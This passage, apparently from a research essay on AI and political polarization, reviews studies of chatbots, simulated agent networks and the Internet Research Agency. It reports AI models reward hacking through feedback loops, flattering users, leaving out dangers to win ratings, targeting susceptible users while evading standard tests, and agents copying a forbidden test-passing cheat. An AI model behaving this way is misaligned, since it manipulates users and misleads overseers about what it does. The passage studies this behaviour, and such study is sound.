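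Some of the tendency to promote polarization may exist before models are trained to win votes or attention. In *Polarization by Default* (2026), language models chose posts to recommend from X, Reddit and Bluesky. On all three platforms, the posts they chose were on average more polarized than the pool they chose from, and the difference was largest on X.

### Feedback loops and users' approval

Earlier experiments had already shown that a model's output can become more hostile without retraining. Pan's dissertation, *Understanding Misalignment in AI Agents* (2026), describes Twitter agents built on GPT-4, a model from 2023. Each agent used feedback on its tweets to write more engaging ones. Over successive rounds, the tweets became more engaging and more toxic, although only the text given to the model had changed.

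Pan calls this in-context reward hacking, in which a feedback loop increases both the measure the model is pursuing and the harmful side effects. It happened even when GPT-4 had instructions to avoid toxic tweets. It was worse in larger Claude 3 models than in smaller ones, and it also happened when four GPT-4 accounts competed. All these models are now old, so the results are weak evidence of how often current ones would do the same. But because the effect develops through feedback, a safety check on an agent's first tweet could miss what it writes after ten rounds.

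*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll et al., 2024) studied approval instead of engagement. The researchers repeatedly retrained Llama-3-8B on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In the political conversations, the user's question revealed an opinion, and the model learned to agree strongly with it, however extreme it was.

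A chatbot like this doesn't favor one political side. It would tell both a far-left user and a far-right user that they are right, so an auditor who averaged its answers might find no bias. If such agreement made people more extreme, their opinions would move further apart. Williams and colleagues' simulation couldn't show whether this would happen to real people. Each political conversation also lasted only one exchange, so the model's reward couldn't depend on the user's later opinions.

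Another of their settings did allow such a gain. Users asked whether they should try something harmful, such as a drug, and then decided whether to do it. The researchers had those who went ahead report a good experience and give higher ratings later in the conversation. The model learned to leave out the dangers, which made users much more likely to go ahead. Kasirzadeh and Evans called this user tampering, in which a system changes the user first and is rewarded afterwards. Williams and colleagues admit that the arrangement is unrealistic, but it shows that an ordinary training method can produce user tampering in conversation if it is rewarded. A political version would need users who gave better ratings once they had become more partisan.

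They also found that a model can learn to target the users who reward harmful behavior. In conversations resembling therapy, only 2% of users rewarded harmful encouragement, but the model learned to identify them from hints in their backgrounds and behaved properly with nearly everyone else. Standard tests for flattery and toxicity often failed to detect the change. A model that encouraged extremism only in receptive users would be similarly hard to detect.

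### Do chatbots moderate their users?

Some commentators expect chatbots to have the opposite effect. *Can AI save the integrity of our news systems?* (Roper, 2026) quotes the writer Dan Williams, who argues that social media shifted power towards the masses and that language models "shift influence back towards expert opinion". Burn-Murdoch reported evidence for this view in the Financial Times that March, in *Social media is populist and polarising; AI may be the opposite*. He set up conversations between the leading chatbots and simulated users whose opinions came from survey data, and found that all the chatbots nudged the users away from the most extreme positions.

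The nudge was partly an assumption. As James Rosen-Birch pointed out in UnHerd (2026), Burn-Murdoch calculated each user's new opinion as 80% of the old one plus 20% of the chatbot's. Take the divided group of four from the start, with opinions of 0.2, 0.2, 0.8 and 0.8. The same formula can give three different results:

| What the chatbot expresses | Users' new opinions | Polarization |
|---|---|---|
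| 0.5 to everyone | 0.26, 0.26, 0.74, 0.74 | 0.23 |
| Each user's own opinion | 0.2, 0.2, 0.8, 0.8 | 0.36 |
| The nearest extreme (0 or 1) | 0.16, 0.16, 0.84, 0.84 | 0.46 |

So the informative part of the experiment is the chatbots' answers. If they were more moderate than the users' opinions, as Burn-Murdoch found, the formula guarantees that opinions will converge. The experiment doesn't test whether real people would move by 20%, or at all. The study he cited for that figure tested chatbots instructed to persuade, which most chatbots aren't.

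In a study by Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026), 4,088 Americans each talked to one of six leading chatbots of 2025 under ordinary instructions. Three quarters discussed policy proposals and the rest discussed travel. *DeliberationBench* compares the results with those of deliberative polls, in which a random sample of citizens reads balanced material, questions experts and discusses the same proposals in small groups.

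On average, the chatbots moved opinions in similar directions to the polls. This gives some support to the idea that chatbots draw people towards better-informed views. But they didn't bring people closer together:

| Measure (opinions scored from 0 to 10) | After talking to a chatbot | After a deliberative poll |
|---|---|---|
| Spread of opinion (standard deviation), American political issues | +0.11 | −0.13 |
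| Gap between Democrats and Republicans, all issues | +0.03 | −0.31 |

The increase in spread was not significantly larger than among people who had talked about travel (p = 0.07), and the change in the party gap was indistinguishable from zero. The experiment therefore found neither the moderating effect that Burn-Murdoch predicted nor clear evidence of polarization. The polls may have brought people together because participants had to talk to one another, which doesn't happen in a private conversation with a chatbot.

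*Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse* (2026) found that after ChatGPT's release, Reddit comments by liberal-leaning and conservative-leaning users moved apart relative to its comparison data, though each shift was less than a tenth of a standard deviation. The study also found that the discussion became more moderate emotionally. Measuring only opinions or only hostility would have missed one of these changes. Many other things changed on Reddit in the same period, so both results may have other causes.

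### What advertising might change

Brady and Finkel replied to the optimists in *Social media polarized us. AI is about to make it worse* (June 2026). They accept that chatbots can reduce belief in conspiracy theories and soften partisan attitudes, but say those results came from chatbots that researchers designed to challenge people with evidence. They argue that a company competing for attention would build the opposite. OpenAI began showing advertisements in ChatGPT in February 2026, and within six weeks they were bringing in revenue at an annual rate of more than $100 million.

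Brady and Finkel think a business that depends on attention will gradually favour whatever keeps people talking, even if advertisements do not influence its chatbot's answers, as OpenAI says of ChatGPT. Chatbots already tend to flatter their users. Brady and Finkel expect that chatbots funded by advertising will also validate users' political grievances and leave users more convinced that the other side is stupid or wicked.

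Good evidence supports the first part of this argument. *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (2026) summarises research which found that flattering chatbots validate users' beliefs almost 50% more than people judging the same situations do, and that users trust and prefer these chatbots. In a master's thesis, *Large Language Models and Polarization* (2026), Tarimanishvili found in 1,400 simulated conversations that ChatGPT and Gemini reinforced users' views more when the users' messages were more extreme. Neither finding shows that the flattery makes people more hostile to their opponents. Hewitt and colleagues' experiment doesn't settle that either, because it tested one conversation of about ten minutes, not months of use.

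Brady and Finkel describe the polarization caused by social media as a by-product of the pursuit of engagement, and they predict the same for chatbots. Flattery that brings a user back is rewarded whether or not the user has become more partisan. A chatbot would learn to promote division as a means of increasing engagement only if partisan users came back more often and its training gave it credit for those later visits. None of these studies measured whether partisan users come back more often.

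The business case for division may also be weaker than Brady and Finkel suggest. *Engagement vs. Commitment* (2026) studied a news publisher and found that polarizing articles increased the time people spent on its site but made them less likely to subscribe and more likely to cancel. During a federal election campaign, an extra click on an article that stirred up feelings against the other side reduced the weekly chance of subscribing by an estimated 1.6 percentage points. The average chance was only 0.63%, so the estimate can't apply literally to a typical reader, but it still suggests that such articles discourage subscribing. Chatbot companies sell both advertisements and subscriptions. If their users behave like this publisher's readers, rewarding a chatbot for time spent would encourage it to provoke them, but rewarding it for subscriptions would not.

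## Communities of AI agents that became polarized

The simulated audiences in those experiments reacted to messages but never to each other. On a real network, people also choose whom to follow and what to pass on, and division can emerge from those choices. To study this, several research groups have built small social networks whose users are language-model agents. Researchers can rerun these simulated communities with one rule changed, which isn't possible with a real community.

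### Partisan clusters on a simple platform

Larooij and Törnberg (2025), in *Can We Fix Social Media?*, built a platform with 500 agents. Each agent had a written persona based on one respondent to the American National Election Studies, a large survey of voters. The persona included details such as age, income, religion, party and hobbies. At each of 10,000 steps, a randomly chosen agent could post about a news headline, repost something from its feed or follow another agent. The language model GPT-4o-mini made the agents' choices.

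Nobody told the agents to form camps, but they sorted themselves by party. The researchers measured this with the E-I index:

(cross-party connections − same-party connections) / all connections

The index is −1 if nobody follows anyone from the other party, and 0 if half of all connections cross party lines. It averaged −0.84 over five runs, which means about 8% of connections crossed party lines. A tenth of the agents held at least three quarters of all followers. Strong partisans had slightly more followers than moderates (a correlation of 0.11).

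These figures describe who followed whom. The agents' politics came from their personas, so the simulation shows agents sorting into camps rather than their opinions moving apart.

Larooij and Törnberg conclude that such problems can arise without recommendation algorithms. But half of each feed consisted of popular posts by agents the reader didn't follow, which is a simple kind of ranking. Better evidence comes from one of the six remedies they tried, which replaced the popular posts with the newest ones:

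| Remedy | Sorting by party | Other effects |
|---|---|---|
| Show the newest posts, not the most popular | No reduction | Most-followed agent had 56 followers instead of 203, but partisans' advantage grew |
| Favour posts with few reposts | No measurable change | Attention somewhat more equal |
| Favour posts from the other party | Little change | Little change |
| Favour empathetic, well-reasoned posts | Index rose from −0.84 to −0.74 | Partisans' advantage shrank, but attention became more concentrated |
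| Hide follower and repost counts | Little change | More following and reposting |
| Hide biographies | Little change | Little change |

Even with the most successful remedy, about 87% of connections were between members of the same party. Larooij and Törnberg attribute this to a feedback loop. Agents repost what they react to, each repost shows the original author to new readers, and some of those readers follow that author. Changing the ranking doesn't remove the loop, which depends only on reposting and following.

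### More recommendations or more reading

*Polarization Dynamics Under Algorithmic Recommendations in LLM-Based Online Social Networks* (Safarpoor Dehkordi, Nasim and colleagues, 2026) simulated agents whose opinions could change. In the main experiments, 100 agents with about five connections each discussed remote work. At each of 200 steps, one agent wrote a post. For every agent who received it, a language model chose the reader's new opinion from 11 positions between −1 and 1, based on the post, the reader's current opinion and how stubborn the reader was. The researchers measured polarization as the average squared distance from the group's mean opinion, which can't exceed 1 on this scale.

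Without recommendations, polarization ended at 0.64. The researchers tried two kinds of recommendation. One added 200 connections before the discussion began, and the other showed each post to four extra agents. They chose the new contacts or readers either by how many connections the agents shared or by a method that also favoured similar opinions. All four combinations raised polarization by 0.05 to 0.12.

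Recommendations also led agents to read more posts. When the researchers stopped each run once agents had read as much as they did without recommendations, after about 113 steps on average, the increase was only 0.04 to 0.08. That is small compared with the standard deviation between runs, which was about 0.15. So part of the original effect came from agents reading more. If people behaved the same way, a system that got its users to read more could polarize them as a by-product. But very large numbers of recommendations sometimes left agents less divided than moderate numbers did, perhaps because more posts reached agents who disagreed with them.

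The polarization also depended on how the language models reacted to disagreement. In separate tests of three models, agents that read a post from the opposing side became more extreme in 27% to 40% of cases. Even a more moderate post from their own side made them more extreme in about a fifth of cases. The researchers hadn't programmed these reactions, so the division arose from interaction, but only between agents that react in this way.

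### Partisans or caricatures of partisans

The main objection to such simulations is that a language model told to be a Republican may imitate a stereotypical Republican. Michailidis, Törnberg and Santos (2026) tested this on Törnberg's platform in *From Caricature to Collective Artifact*. They left the platform unchanged and removed political statements from the personas in three stages: first lists of what each agent loved and hated, then statements such as "You are a strong Democrat", and finally the agent's 2020 vote. The agents kept their ideology and their views on the country's most important problems.

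| Removed from personas | Gap in warmth towards the two parties | Connections across party lines |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 15 points larger than in the human survey | Almost none |
| Loves and hates | Matched the survey | Almost none |
| Party as well | Smaller than in the survey | Large increase |
| Past vote as well | Smaller still | Close to real Twitter networks |

When agents were given full personas, every Democratic agent described Republicans as hypocritical, selfish and mean, and every Republican agent said the same of Democrats. For comparison, 21.5% of connections among American legislators on Twitter cross party lines, and legislators are probably more partisan than most users.

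Michailidis and colleagues suggest that the problem comes from turning survey answers into instructions. People answer survey questions about politics even if they seldom think about it, but an agent given a persona is reminded of its party every time it acts. Adding "You love soccer" or "You hate soccer" did not weaken the effect.

The near-total separation that Larooij and Törnberg found therefore came largely from a few sentences in the personas. Their feedback loop may still exist, but alone it doesn't seem to divide a network more than real networks are divided. Removing sentences didn't make the personas realistic, since no version matched all the human data. The version whose warmth towards each party matched the human data still had almost no connections between the parties.

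*Generative Exaggeration in LLM Social Agents* (2025) reports similar exaggeration in agents imitating real users. The agents overused partisan hashtags and were more hostile than the users themselves. They caricatured right-leaning users more than left-leaning ones, and giving the models more information about a user could make the exaggeration worse.

The errors don't always exaggerate division, however. In *Validating LLM-generated political networks with survey-reported partisan exposure* (2026), Tonin, Tizzoni and colleagues had five models choose friends for 100 personas and compared the results with what the corresponding survey respondents had said about their friends and family. Three models separated Democrats and Republicans too much. The other two mainly gave all personas, including Republicans, too few Republican friends. Two networks could also be equally sorted by politics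 overall but give the same persona quite different friends.

Results can even depend on how a persona is formatted. Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, had agents play a repeated game in which each player chooses whether to cooperate. Changing the persona's format but not its meaning shifted one model's cooperation rate by 76 percentage points and another's by one point. In their echo-chamber simulation, measures of polarization shifted with the structure of the network. They argue that researchers should claim no more than robustness checks support.

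Defenders can reply that a simulation may be useful without being realistic in every respect. Larooij and Törnberg say they wanted to identify mechanisms, not match exact figures, and they found the same general patterns with two other language models. This answers the concern that the results were peculiar to one model, but not the concern about personas, because Michailidis and colleagues found that problem in several models too.

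Direct comparison with people is a stronger defence of such simulations. *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms* (2026) reports a simulation with 13,835 agents in which adding verified news to feeds increased engagement with news. A comparable study of people found an effect in the same direction and of similar size relative to the amount of news added. This is encouraging for simulations of what users click on, but it doesn't show whether agents come to dislike each other for the same reasons people do.

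### Division that researchers introduced

On some platforms, AI agents take part as themselves rather than standing in for people. Moltbook, which resembles Reddit, has more than 100,000 AI agents as users. *GraphWake* (Bu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) recreated some of its discussions, using the recorded personas and histories of agents that had taken part. Whether the agents resemble humans matters much less here. However, each simulated community ran on a single model, while a real platform may mix many.

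Between 30 and 50 agents discussed questions such as what it means for an AI to say that it wants something. The researchers reinforced the opinions that a tenth of the agents already held, on every side of the question. They tested 48 combinations of eight questions, two language models and three systems for storing agents' memories. Both of their measures of polarization rose in 44 of the combinations. On average, the spread of opinion rose from 0.098 to 0.146, and the separation between supporters and opponents rose from 0.130 to 0.213.

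Most of the increase came from agents that the researchers had not targeted. These agents read the targeted agents' posts, adopted their arguments and repeated them. When the researchers hid the targeted agents' posts from everyone else in two of the discussions, most of the effect disappeared, though in one of them the spread of opinion still ended at 0.155 instead of 0.124. This was instructed division, because the researchers set out to cause it, but it spread mostly through ordinary conversation. An investigator who looked only at the agents driving the later increase would find no instruction to divide anyone.

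Targeting more agents didn't reliably widen the separation between the camps. In one set of tests, the separation was 0.059 when the researchers targeted 5% of agents, 0.081 at 10% and 0.056 at 20%. Bu and colleagues suspect that moving too many agents towards one camp makes the community more one-sided. As with Chen and Rácz's adversary, whether extra influence divides a group depends on its members' existing opinions.

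In *Understanding Online Polarization Through Human-Agent Interaction in a Synthetic LLM-Based Social Network*, Donkers and Ziegler (2025) placed people among agents after setting how divided the agents would be. Each of 122 participants spent ten minutes alone on a platform where 30 agents had been arguing about universal basic income. Some participants saw agents that held extreme opinions and wrote emotionally, while others saw agents that held moderate opinions and admitted doubt. Feeds were either balanced or tilted 70 to 30 towards one side.

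| Measure | Polarized agents | Moderate agents |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived polarization (1 to 5) | 4.46 | 3.35 |
| Perceived emotionality (1 to 5) | 3.58 | 2.44 |
| Perceived uncertainty (1 to 5) | 2.07 | 2.90 |
| Comments written per participant | 0.28 | 0.77 |

The participants clearly noticed the difference, but their own opinions didn't change significantly more among polarized agents (p = 0.065). They spent only ten minutes on the platform, and the researchers had picked a topic on which few people have firm views. Participants commented less among polarized agents, so a system rewarded for comments would have done better on the moderate platform, at least with these fairly moderate participants. The total number of reactions depended on the tilt of the feed, but not significantly on how polarized the agents were.

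In a longer paper, *Human-Agent Interaction in Synthetic Social Networks* (2025), Donkers and Ziegler also let the agents' opinions change, using a rule they wrote themselves. An agent moves towards a message if the difference between their opinions is within its tolerance, and away from the message if the difference is larger. With a tolerance of 1, for example, an agent at 0.5 moves towards a message at 0 and away from one at −1. Completely separated camps ended up less extreme than camps with moderate contact. This follows from the rule, because agents that never meet a distant opinion are never pushed away from one. Under the averaging rule that Chen and Rácz used, contact would have brought the camps together.

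### Agents with a campaign to win

No agent in these simulations could choose division as a means to another goal. Larooij and Törnberg's agents had no goal beyond acting in character, and the agents discussing remote work only wrote posts and updated their opinions. Bu and colleagues wanted division for its own sake, and Donkers and Ziegler set the division in advance.

*Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents* (Orlando, Saeedi and colleagues, 2025) came closer by giving agents a goal and letting them choose the tactics. Ten campaign agents had to promote a political candidate and spread a hashtag among 40 ordinary agents, half of whom were sympathetic. In one version, the campaigners knew only the goal. In another, they also knew who their teammates were. In a third, they met every five rounds to review results and propose strategies, and a separate agent listed their five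 most common suggestions.

Five tactics kept emerging from these meetings:

- boost posts that were already doing well
- keep the message consistent
- approach receptive users
- promote each other's posts
- repeat the same key phrases

Dividing the audience was not among them. Much of the coordination came from the campaigners knowing who their teammates were. Without any meetings, this knowledge raised the share of their reposts that went to each other's posts from 82% to 96%.

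This is only weak evidence that agents wouldn't choose division. The goal favoured one candidate, so splitting the audience had no obvious value. A list of the most common suggestions would also leave out an unusual tactic that only one agent thought of. The researchers didn't measure whether the ordinary agents became more polarized. They might have, because sympathetic agents adopted the hashtag much sooner than opponents did.

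A one-sided campaign can divide a community as a by-product. He, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Agents Make Collective Belief Dynamics Programmable*, placed 80 persuaders among 200 agents imitating Reddit users and told the persuaders to oppose the majority view. Without the persuaders, 89.4% of the imitated users ended up in favour of capitalism and 2% against. With them, 58.8% were in favour and 35.2% against. If supporters count as 1, opponents as −1 and everyone else as 0, the variance rises from 0.15 to 0.88, close to its maximum of 1. The persuaders were trying to convert people, and the community became divided because they succeeded with only a third of it. On feminism, the same number of persuaders barely increased the opposition.

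He and colleagues also set the persuaders' style. In a test on abortion, compassionate arguments moved more agents overall than moral condemnation, although condemnation had a disproportionate effect on agents with strong commitments. Similarly, when Safarpoor Dehkordi and colleagues added a dismissive sentence to a post, the share of opponents who moved towards the post's author fell from 53% to 27%. If people react like these agents, a system rewarded for converting opponents would often have reason to avoid hostility. Rewarding a system for attention or for followers on one side could have the opposite effect, but neither team tested this.

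Researchers could apply Ward and colleagues' test for an instrumental strategy by giving agents such a reward, letting them choose their own tactics over many rounds, and varying whether a divided audience helps them.

### Whether a divisive tactic would spread

The campaigners in Orlando and colleagues' study often copied what had worked for others. One explained that it was repeating a message similar to one that had already gained support. If one agent in a large group discovered that dividing people was effective, the others might not need to discover it for themselves.

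Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, shows how fast this can happen with a different forbidden tactic. He gave agents programming problems in which one automatic test was faulty and would reject correct code. Agents could report the fault or cheat by writing code to pass the faulty test, which their instructions forbade. Only 7% of agents working alone cheated, compared with 94% of agents who could see that a teammate had cheated and that the system had accepted the work.

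Cheating also spread when nothing indicated that it was accepted. Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the work of six neighbours, and planted one persistent cheater in each. On the first problem, where honest agents gave no warnings, the share of cheaters rose from 11% to 30% within three more rounds. Across the networks, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

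One accepted cheat raised the cheating rate from 9% to 86% in GPT-4.1 and from 17% to 58% in GPT-5.6 Terra, but Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated. In the networks, warnings from honest agents held cheating to 12% after three rounds, compared with 30% without them. Warnings helped much less once the system had accepted a cheat, when 82% of agents still cheated after being warned.

Agents didn't always carry the habit of cheating over to new work. Within one conversation, 70% of those that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again on a new problem, compared with 32% of those that hadn't. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's written notes, 39% cheated. In the large networks, none of the 3,055 agents cheated on the second problem.

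Divisive posts might spread among agents on a social network much as the cheats did, because likes and shares could act as the sign of acceptance, and agents can learn from a successful post how to write another. But a cheat succeeds at once, while the benefit of a more divided audience would come later and be hard to trace to any one post. Agents that copy whatever has just done well would copy posts that get quick reactions, whether or not those posts divide anyone. If the posts did divide people in a way that made similar posts more successful, copying could reinforce the division without anyone planning it, as retraining a campaign's model on real voters might.

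## The Internet Research Agency's accounts on both sides of American disputes

Office staff in St Petersburg made the best documented attempt to divide a real public. They worked for the Internet Research Agency, which operated from 2013 to 2023 and belonged to Yevgeny Prigozhin, a businessman close to Vladimir Putin who also led the Wagner Group, a private army. They posed as ordinary Americans on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter and YouTube. In February 2018 the U.S. Department of Justice announced an indictment of 13 Russians and three Russian companies, including the agency. The fullest official account is the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Russian Active Measures Campaigns and Interference in the 2016 U.S. Election*, which came out in October 2019 and relies largely on data from the platforms.

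By 2015 the agency had about 400 employees working 12-hour shifts. Its American department, which existed by April 2014, grew to more than 80 people by July 2016. The agency belonged to a wider programme with a budget of more than $1.25 million a month, which also paid for operations inside Russia and in other countries. The agency's staff wrote about 61,500 Facebook posts, 116,000 Instagram posts and between 8.5 and 10.4 million tweets (the committee gives both totals). More than half of the tweets were in Russian. Facebook estimated that up to 126 million Americans came into contact with the agency's posts on its platform. Advertising, which got most of the early press attention, cost only about $100,000 over two years.

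### Opposed accounts on policing, Islam and vaccines

Arif, Stewart and Starbird (2018) studied the agency's accounts in a dispute over race and policing in *Acting the Part*. They had already collected 2016 tweets that discussed shootings and mentioned Black Lives Matter or its rival slogans, Blue Lives Matter and All Lives Matter. When Twitter gave Congress a list of 2,752 agency accounts, the researchers recognised some of the names. They mapped who had retweeted whom among 22,020 accounts and found that 92% belonged to either a left-leaning or a right-leaning cluster. Of the 29 agency accounts with a real presence in the network, 22 were in the left cluster and 7 in the right. The researchers warn against comparing the two numbers because Twitter's list was incomplete.

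In the left cluster, the agency's staff posed as proud Black Americans and local Black news outlets. In the right cluster, they posed as white conservatives from southern states and as Republican or Tea Party groups. The left-wing accounts called police officers killers, while the right-wing ones blamed Black Lives Matter for the murder of police officers. Much of what they posted was friendlier. The left-wing accounts celebrated Black History Month and promoted Black-owned businesses, and the right-wing ones honoured veterans and marked Thanksgiving.

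Arif and colleagues suggest that the harsher posts could both attract people who agreed with them and confirm the worst stereotypes their opponents held. For example, one left-wing account circulated what it said was footage of a police officer assaulting a Black teenager. The story could anger the left at first, and then the right once people had exposed it as false. But retweets very rarely carried the agency's posts from one cluster to the other, so opponents may not have seen many of them.

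In Houston, the agency brought the two sides together in person. According to the Senate committee, the agency's "Heart of Texas" page, which eventually had more than 250,000 followers, advertised a protest against Islam outside an Islamic centre at noon on May 21, 2016. Its "United Muslims of America" page, which had more than 325,000 followers, advertised a demonstration in support of Islamic knowledge at the same place and time. Neither set of advertisements mentioned the other event. People came to both, and the two groups shouted at each other. The agency spent $200 promoting the two events.

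*Weaponized Health Communication* (Broniatowski, Jamison and colleagues, 2018) compared tweets about vaccines by Russian trolls, automated accounts and average users between July 2014 and September 2017. The trolls posted about vaccines more often than average users and wrote equal numbers of messages for and against them, according to *Characteristics of Antivaccine Messages on Social Media*, a review of research on the subject. Accounts that spread spam and malware leaned against vaccines, perhaps because antivaccine messages attracted clicks. KQED quoted Broniatowski as having "a very strong suspicion" that the trolls wanted to create discord, but this motive is inferred from what they posted.

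When most people already agree, posting equally on both sides moves opinion toward an even split. Suppose 90 people out of 100 support vaccination, and the posts on each side convert a tenth of the people who disagree with them. Nine supporters become opponents and one opponent becomes a supporter, so support falls to 82%. Kunievsky's measure of polarization, *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the share of people who support vaccination, rises from 0.09 to about 0.15. Broniatowski and colleagues similarly argue that a staged debate creates a false equivalence between the two sides and erodes the public consensus.

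### The agency's preferred candidate

Although the agency ran many opposed accounts, it clearly cared what Americans believed about the 2016 election. The Senate committee found that the agency supported Donald Trump and opposed Hillary Clinton almost without exception. Managers told staff to criticise Clinton and every other candidate except Trump and Bernie Sanders, and reprimanded one employee for writing too few posts against Clinton. An outside team that analysed the data for the committee found no pro-Clinton content from before the election.

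The agency encouraged conservatives to vote for Trump and people on the left, especially Black Americans, to stay at home or vote for someone other than Clinton. Young Mie Kim, who studied the agency's Facebook advertisements, found no comparable attempt to discourage right-wing voters. The left-wing and right-wing accounts were therefore working towards the same election result, even though they disagreed about the police.

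Arif and colleagues found that accounts in both clusters also told their followers not to trust established news organisations. This is directional influence, and an investigator who looked only at what the accounts said about race would miss it.

However, only about 6% of the agency's tweets, 7% of its Facebook posts and 18% of its Instagram posts named Trump or Clinton. The Senate committee cautions against reading much into these shares, since a propagandist may publish a lot of harmless material to win trust for a few important messages. But the agency's behaviour after the election is harder to explain as support for Trump. Its activity rose by 59% on Facebook and 238% on Instagram, and its left-wing accounts began calling for his impeachment. In November 2016 its staff organised one New York rally to support him and another to protest against his victory.

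Helping Trump and dividing Americans could both have served a broader aim of weakening the United States. The agency also attacked Republicans it considered hostile to Russia, including Mitt Romney when Trump was considering him for secretary of state. A former employee said the aim was to turn Americans against their own government, not to make them like Russia. An organisation with this aim cares about how a dispute over policing affects the country, not which side wins.

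### Three explanations for posting on both sides

The agency may have posted on both sides because it wanted division. It may instead have been gathering followers in both camps so that it could later steer them towards something else. Or its staff may simply have written whatever met their quotas and drew a reaction. Each explanation predicts something that the others don't:

| Explanation | What we would expect to see | What fits badly |
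|---|---|---|
| Division was the goal | Attempts to make the two sides clash, with no lasting preference between them | Accounts on both sides opposed Clinton, and the agency discouraged voting only on the left |
| The agency was building audiences for later use | Long runs of agreeable posts, then messages that serve one outcome | It arranged rival demonstrations and turned its left-wing followers against the president it had helped |
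| Staff were meeting quotas and seeking engagement | Large amounts of whatever was popular, with no consistent political line | Managers specified which candidates to attack and what conclusions to reach |

The two demonstrations in Houston are the best evidence that the agency's goal was division. An organisation that only wanted followers, or a high count of events, could have held them on different days. Holding them together made sense if the agency wanted a confrontation. But this was a single occasion, and it doesn't establish the purpose of millions of ordinary posts.

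The Senate committee gives an example that fits audience-building better. A page called "Army of Jesus", which gathered more than 216,000 followers, posted almost nothing but short religious messages in late October 2016. On November 1, a week before the election, it claimed that Clinton approved of removing God from the Pledge of Allegiance, and the next day it went back to religious messages. The agency also gathered people it could call on for practical help, such as a Black activist it paid about $700 to teach 12 self-defence classes in a park.

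The agency's activity surged on October 6, 2016, when it sent nearly 18,000 tweets, many of them from left-wing accounts. The next day, WikiLeaks began publishing emails stolen from Clinton's campaign chairman. Researchers at Clemson University suspect that the agency was stirring up Sanders's supporters in preparation for the release, but nobody has established a connection between the tweets and the release.

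Quotas affected the daily work. One employee had to write five political posts, ten nonpolitical posts and at least 150 comments per shift. Leaked documents from 2014 set a target of 500 subscribers within a month. A journalist who investigated the agency described its managers as "obsessed with statistics" such as page views and clicks. Staff who missed their quotas paid a penalty, while bonuses made up only about 1.4% of the programme's budget.

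In the spring of 2015, the agency's staff used Facebook to invite New Yorkers to a gathering with free hot dogs. According to an investigation by the Russian outlet RBC, enough people responded that the agency began using Facebook events much more. Facebook eventually identified about 130 of the agency's events, and 62,500 users had said they would attend one.

But quotas explain the volume of the staff's posts better than their content. Each morning, employees received a list of themes and the conclusions their posts should reach. Darren Linvill, one of the Clemson researchers, found that the agency switched between its left-wing and right-wing accounts from hour to hour as the news changed. The agency seems to have assigned staff according to a plan.

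The three explanations can all be true of different people in the same organisation. Its leaders may have wanted a divided and weakened rival, its managers may have treated the election as one opportunity among many, and an employee on a night shift may have wanted to finish 150 comments. The organisation as a whole sowed division at least partly on purpose, even if it was a by-product for that employee, so posts alone would be a poor guide to the organisation's aims.

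### Did the posts change anyone's mind?

When a former FBI agent told the Senate in 2017 that Russia had run the most effective influence campaign in history, nobody had yet measured the campaign's effect on people's opinions. The Internet Research Agency's Facebook posts had drawn 76.5 million reactions, comments and shares, and its Instagram posts 187 million, but these totals only measure how much people responded.

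Christopher Bail and colleagues (2020) made an early attempt to measure the effect of the agency's accounts. They surveyed American Twitter users twice, starting in late 2017, and checked which of them had interacted with the accounts between the surveys. According to *Reduced trolling on Russian holidays and daily US Presidential election odds*, they found no evidence that these interactions had substantially changed any of six political attitudes and behaviours. They suggest this was because the people who interacted with the accounts were already highly polarized. The study covered only one month, a year after the election, when Twitter had already removed many of the accounts.

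In *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter*, Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues (2023) surveyed 1,496 Americans in April 2016 and again just before the election, then asked them afterwards how they had voted. They also collected 1.2 billion tweets from the accounts these people followed, to count how many of the agency's tweets could have appeared in each person's feed.

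One percent of the respondents accounted for 70% of all exposure to tweets from Russian accounts. People who called themselves strong Republicans were exposed to about nine times as many of these tweets as Democrats or independents were. So although the agency posted on both sides, in this sample it mostly reached people on one side, who already tended to support Trump. In the last month of the campaign, respondents' feeds contained an average of 4 tweets a day from Russian accounts, compared with 106 from national news organisations and 35 from politicians.

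The agency could be much more prominent in a particular argument. In the conversation Arif and colleagues studied, its accounts received about 3% of all retweets, and two of them were among the ten most retweeted accounts in the left cluster.

Eady and colleagues found no meaningful relationship between exposure and changes in people's positions on eight issues, their ideology or their vote. They also found none with polarization, defined as how far apart people thought Clinton and Trump were. The estimated change in Trump's vote was −0.18 percentage points, with a range from −1.15 to +0.78. The top of that range is about equal to Trump's 0.77-point margin in Wisconsin, but only about a fifth of American adults used Twitter, and Clinton would have needed more than Wisconsin to win the election.

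These results are strong evidence against the idea that the tweets transformed their readers, but weaker evidence against small effects. For most outcomes, Eady and colleagues could rule out a relationship larger than 0.2 standard deviations. They could easily have missed an effect as small as the 0.03 standard deviations that Stray and colleagues found when they changed people's feeds. Exposure also wasn't random, so the study can't separate the effect of the tweets from other differences between people who had many in their feeds and people who had few.

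### Replies to the negative findings

The studies may have begun too late to detect this influence. The agency had been tweeting to Americans in English since 2013, and its activity had grown considerably by 2015. Anyone it had influenced by then would have changed their opinions before Eady and colleagues' first survey. But if early tweets worked, later ones should probably have had some effect too, and the agency was most active around the election.

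A better reply is that Eady and colleagues could have missed a rise in affective polarization, because they didn't report ratings of warmth towards the parties. They also looked only at the text of tweets, while the agency got most of its reactions on Instagram, where it relied heavily on pictures. Surveys about opinions may miss changes in behaviour as well. *Reduced trolling on Russian holidays and daily US Presidential election odds* cites a working paper that found a correlation between contact from the agency's automated accounts and later changes in how often Twitter users tweeted and in the sentiment of their tweets.

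The campaign could also have worked through the reaction to it. News outlets reported that foreign agents had manipulated an election, and some Americans came to doubt whether the result was legitimate. Eady and colleagues think the campaign's largest effect may have been to convince Americans that it had succeeded, but they didn't test this. If they are right, the damage depended more on discovery and publicity than on how persuasive the posts were, and the agency might have done much of the same damage with one-sided posts.

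### What an AI could learn from the record

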